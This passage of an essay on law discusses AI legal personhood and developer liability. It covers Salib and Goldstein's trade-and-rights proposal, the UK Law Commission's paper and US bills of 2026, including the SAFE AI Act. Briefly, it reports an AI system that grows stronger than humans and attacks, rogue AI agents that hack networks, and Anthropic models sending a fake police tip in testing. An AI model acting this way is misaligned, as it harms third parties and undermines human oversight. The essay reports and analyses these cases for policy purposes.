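Even with these better numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but does not create that trust. A legislature that grants property rights can also take them away, and an AI system able to make long-term plans would know that. Salib and Goldstein answer that the deals can start small, so neither side has to trust the other with much at first.

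The more serious objection concerns an AI system that grows much stronger than humans. Trade keeps the peace only while each side gains more from trading than it would from winning a conflict. Property rights might also help such a system become stronger, since it could buy computers and hire people. Salib and Goldstein discuss the limits of their proposal and do not present it as a complete solution.

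Their argument does not require releasing developers from liability. A legislature could give AI systems all three rights and leave every claim against their developers in place. An AI system that wanted to keep its money would have its own reason to prevent fires, but, like the developer, it would have enough reason only if it owned enough to cover the harm it might do. If it owned €100,000, a sensor that cut the chance of a fire from 10% to 2% would be worth only €8,000 to it, so it would not pay the €20,000 price either.

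### The gap that the Law Commission identified

In its 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission was concerned first with the victims of systems so autonomous that "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm they cause, as quoted by PPC Land.

The UK Law Commission's paper makes no proposals for reform, as MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) reports. It describes legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option. The commission found it "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough for legal personality, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It raised the option anyway because AI was developing so quickly that a suitable system might arrive in the near future.

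According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper lists two advantages of legal personality. It would fill the gaps in liability, and it might encourage innovation. These advantages conflict in the fire case. The robot's personality fills the gap only if there is enough money to compensate the family, and it encourages the developer mainly by sparing it that cost. If the robot's liability replaced the developer's, the €300,000 the family lost would in effect subsidise the developer. Under joint liability, the family would get its money, but the developer would save nothing.

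Supporters can reply that a legislature may have good reasons to subsidise a useful new industry. Several countries give vaccine makers some protection from lawsuits, but they usually pay injured patients from a public scheme, so the cost of an injury does not fall on one family.

Strict liability would fill the gap without creating a new legal person. Whittaker, in *Should AI be given legal personality?*, also notes the difficulty of finding the person responsible for an AI system. A register of developers and operators would help identify that person. The commission also has a product liability project pending, according to the law firm Steptoe. That project could do more for victims than a decision about personality would.

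### What Congress proposed in late 2026

Members of the US Congress faced the same gap in autumn 2026, and all their main proposals put liability on companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent.

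The Trump administration also wanted developers to be liable, but thought existing law already made them liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House told AI companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

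The proposals differ mainly in whether a careful developer would have to pay:

| Proposal | Stage | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Senate bill | Developers for defective products, and deployers for misuse or unauthorised changes |
| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Discussion draft | Developers and deployers that breach a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Senate bill | Developers and operators of agents that hack, if developers failed to set reasonable limits |
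| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Discussion draft | Developers, even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Discussion draft | Developers, for unintended actions of their models against third parties |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is "available and solvent", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A developer who can pay would therefore stay in the case rather than be replaced as a defendant. The March draft relies on a duty of care instead, according to the same firm's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing another duty of care in September, in a bill that would also have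 overridden state AI laws.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law for hacking by their AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had called for the law at a hearing the day before, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

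Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would be stricter. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and reasonable care would be no defence.

In the fire example, both approaches would probably lead the developer to fit the sensor. Under a rule of reasonable care, a developer that skipped a precaution costing €20,000 and worth €32,000 would be careless by the usual economic test, and so liable for the fire. The approaches differ on who bears the loss from fires that happen even with the sensor, an expected €8,000 per robot. Families bear it under the reasonable care rule, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, while the developer bears it under the CLAIM Act.

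Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never think of. A judge can ask why a robot had no heat sensor, but is unlikely to know whether another month of training would have made it safer. This advantage matters more for AI than for products such as stoves. However, a developer that has to pay for every accident may keep a useful product off the market.

In *'Strict liability'*, Desai argues that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies trying to profit from AI. Courts could introduce it without a new statute by treating AI as abnormally dangerous, as they treat explosives. That classification seems plausible for an agent that can break into computer networks, but less so for a cooking robot.

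States could also adopt a model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published in July 2026. The bill treats the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A victim could collect full damages from any company in the supply chain that shared responsibility for the harm. A developer would not count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model.

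### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. The bill's full name is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

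Most of the draft is about preventing harm. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and calls this an "ambitious liability regime".

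The word "unintended" closes the gap that Weil described. A victim of hacking would not have to prove that anybody meant the model to break into a network, because the developer would be liable when nobody did. The the phrase "third parties" limits who is covered. If a robot in Ohio running one of these models burned down its owner's house and scorched the house next door, the neighbour would clearly be a third party, but the developer could argue that the owner was not, because she bought the robot and accepted the developer's terms. She might then have to rely on ordinary product liability.

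The draft also provides for civil penalties, but these would go to the government. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. None of the late 2026 proposals had become law by 4 December. The Congress that received them ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Whether AI personhood could coexist with it

Under a federal law like the SAFE AI Act, a state could make an AI system a legal person, provided the developer stayed liable. The neighbour could then sue both the robot and the developer. The neighbour could still sue both if the state required the robot to carry insurance, as long as the policy did not limit what the developer owed.

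If Congress passed the proposal, a state could not free developers from the liability it imposes by making the AI liable instead, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could protect people better than the federal law does, whereas removing the developer as a defendant would leave an injured person with less protection.

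Developers would probably still try to use the robot's new status, for example by arguing that the robot was an independent person and that nobody should have to pay for another person's decisions. The law already rejects this argument for employees, who are legal persons too. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by adding a sentence saying that a model's legal status does not affect its developer's liability.

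Deciding who counts as a model's developer would be harder. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a stranger retrains it, and the new version ends up controlling an LLC without members. If that company's robot starts a fire, the original developer will argue that the retrained model is no longer its own, and the stranger may be impossible to find. Congress would have to decide how much retraining makes someone else the developer.
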